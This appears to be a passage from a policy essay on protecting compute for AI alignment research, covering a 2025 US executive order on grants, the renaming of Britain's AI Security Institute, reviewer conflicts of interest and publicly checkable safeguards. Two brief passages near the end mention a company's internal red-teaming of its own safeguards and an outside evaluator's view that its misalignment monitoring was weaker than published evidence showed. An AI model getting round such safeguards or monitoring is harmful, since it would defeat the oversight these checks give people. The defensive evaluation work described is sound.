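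Their compute would be cheaper, because much of this work needs only moderate amounts and can use a shared service like the National Deep Inference Fabric. An open call might keep the work going, but reviewers may no longer believe in it now that two leading teams have publicly explained why they moved on. To guard against the directors being wrong, a funder could set aside a share of compute for agendas that companies have recently left.

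### Political appointees and American grants

President Trump's August 2025 executive order, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (Federal Register, 2025), gives political appointees a much larger role in choosing which research to fund. Senior appointees or their delegates must approve each agency's calls for proposals and check awards before the agency makes them. They must use their "independent judgment" and may not routinely defer to anyone's recommendations. Where applicable, awards must "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities". Agencies may still use peer review, as long as its recommendations "remain advisory".

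ARIA's reviewers also only advise, but the programme directors who can overrule them are technical specialists judging the merits of the work. An appointee under the order needs no expertise in the subject and can reject an excellent proposal because it doesn't serve the president's priorities. The order requires only one expert in the field to review each scientific grant.

Some of the complaints in the order are reasonable. Good applications take specialist help that poorer institutions can't afford, and under the order agencies should fund a broad range of recipients instead of "repeat players". Weinberg might have agreed with its criticism of research that has little social value. A president who cared about alignment could also use these powers to support it, though the next president could use them to end that support.

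The order also tells agencies to write grant terms that let them end an award when it no longer fits their priorities. An ARPA-style manager can stop a failing project, but these terms let an agency end a successful one too. Researchers would have good reason to avoid slow work, because a longer project is more likely to lose its grant before it finishes. If an award has a 10% chance of ending this way each year, a one-year project has a 90% chance of finishing and a four-year project about 66%.

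It is unclear whether the order covers GPU-hours, since it applies to grants, cooperative agreements and similar financial assistance but doesn't mention computing time. But the NAIRR pilot lets applicants cite earlier grants as evidence of merit, so political choices about grants can affect who gets compute. The order can also affect AI research, since its examples of bad spending include NSF grants for AI tools to censor social media. An appointee could easily mistake a study of how to make a model refuse dangerous requests for work on such tools.

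Biologists objected to the executive order at once, and *White House Issues Executive Order on Oversight of Federal Grants* (Seger, 2025), a bulletin from a federation of biology societies, called it the latest attempt to subvert peer review. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed a rule that would give appointees the final say on research grants across the government (Vergano, 2026, *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say on research grants*). Hal Duncan, the nominee for deputy director of the budget office, promoted the plan, and the administration hoped to finish it that summer (Scholtes, 2026, *OMB nominee touts plan to give Trump appointees power to kill grants*).

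The public sent in almost half a million comments, and opponents threatened to sue (Roll Call, *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules*, 2026). Physicists feared being excluded from international projects like the one that found the Higgs boson (Song, *How Trump's "America First" Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out*, 2026).

Congress then blocked the rule, but only until 11 December. The block was part of a temporary funding law that the Senate passed by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and Trump signed it on 2 September, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). In early December, none of the funding bills before Congress would have extended the block, according to an appeal to scientists, *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*.

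Even while the block was in force, several agencies adopted parts of the rule on their own. *Protecting Research in the Final Stretch of 2026* (Ngun, 2026) lists political checks on awards before release, wider powers to end projects and new limits on international work. Ngun campaigns against the rule, but also reports that NSF scaled back some of its changes after public comments and pressure from Congress. NSF, which leads the NAIRR pilot, has had no confirmed director for more than a year and a half, and its acting director retires at the end of December. The nominee, James O'Neill, comes from venture capital, and Ngun expects him to favour AI and commercial priorities. Those priorities could bring more compute without more alignment research.

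### AISI's new name

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as AI that helps people build chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit fraud and child abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

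AISI launched the Alignment Project five months later, although none of those examples is alignment and a researcher could reasonably have expected it to lose interest in the subject. The new name may even have helped, if ministers found security easier to defend than safety, but that is a guess. AISI's alignment work grew under a name that seemed to leave it out, unlike the American pilot's safety theme, which shrank when the pilot's focus areas changed. A body's awards are better evidence of its priorities than its name is, but outsiders have no such evidence for AISI's reserved compute.

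### Conflicts of interest among reviewers

Peer reviewers can also lose sight of the goal, and in their case it can happen without anyone announcing a change. Suppose companies employ a fifth of the people qualified to review alignment proposals. A randomly chosen panel of three then has about a 10% chance of a company majority. If companies hire until they employ half of the qualified reviewers, the chance rises to 50% without any funder changing a rule.

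The field is small, and people move between its organizations. Joe Carlsmith led a research team at Open Philanthropy, a large donor to AI safety, before joining Anthropic in November 2025 to help design its model's character, as Carlsmith described in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). The move was not improper, but it shows how easily a reviewer could be an applicant's former funder or future colleague.

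Excluding everyone with a connection might lead to worse choices. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Danielle Li found that NIH reviewers were better informed about projects in their own area but also more biased towards them. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias.

This seems to conflict with the medical school experiment in which reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. But those reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals, and NIH reviewers do. Experts may judge familiar ideas harshly but still be more lenient with applicants they know.

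*Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (2017) gives more direct evidence about established groups. At a computing conference, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin assigned each paper to four reviewers, two who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by 1.63 for papers by famous authors, 1.58 for those from top universities and 2.10 for those from top companies. If a paper from a top company had a 20% chance of a favourable recommendation from a reviewer who couldn't see the names, it would have about a 34% chance from one who could.

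A compute programme can't hide applicants' names throughout the review, because someone has to check that the team can run the experiment. Reviewers could first judge the research question without seeing names, and technical staff could then check the team and its code. In a small field reviewers will often guess who wrote a proposal, so this would reduce the advantage a name gives without removing it.

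### Safeguards that someone can check

OpenAI's pledge failed partly because it had no agreed measure. A usable promise would specify the machines, the share of hours in each quarter, the kinds of work that qualify and the person who allocates the hours. INCITE's published 60% share comes much closer, and it survived when the US Energy Department redivided the remaining computing time. One case doesn't prove that institutions keep to the percentages they publish, but users could at least have seen a cut. Publishing a share would give the same protection to a mission-directed programme whose parent body wanted the GPUs for something else.

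Funders can also keep their original commitments public. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of safety goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that would match everyone in its public bounty programme, with a deadline of January 2027. It declared success in October, after a comparison with bounties on its biological weapons safeguards. Because the original wording is still public, readers can see that the goal also mentioned chemical weapons and ask whether the test covered them. Superalignment had a deadline but no comparable test for its compute. Anthropic still assesses its own work, however, and a compute programme would need to publish more than its successes, including the hours it awarded, the hours teams used and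 its reasons for each change of plan.

Outside evaluators can find things that a public record leaves out. METR, a group that assesses AI risks, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the criticisms METR made that October. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. But examples missing from the public version led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. An evaluator with similar access to a compute programme could read the rejected proposals and the reviewers' comments, and judge whether alignment research had lost compute hours to other work. That access would need to be guaranteed, since those in charge could otherwise refuse it if they had something to hide.

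Fixed terms have more mixed effects. A three-year term stops a panel reviewer from favouring the same research agenda for a decade, but a new director may want a new strategy, as ARIA's did. ARIA limited the disruption by keeping its toolmakers' existing contracts. A compute programme could go further and let directors end an award for poor results but not for a change in priorities. A director who disliked an inherited project could still call its results poor, so someone outside the programme would have to hear appeals.
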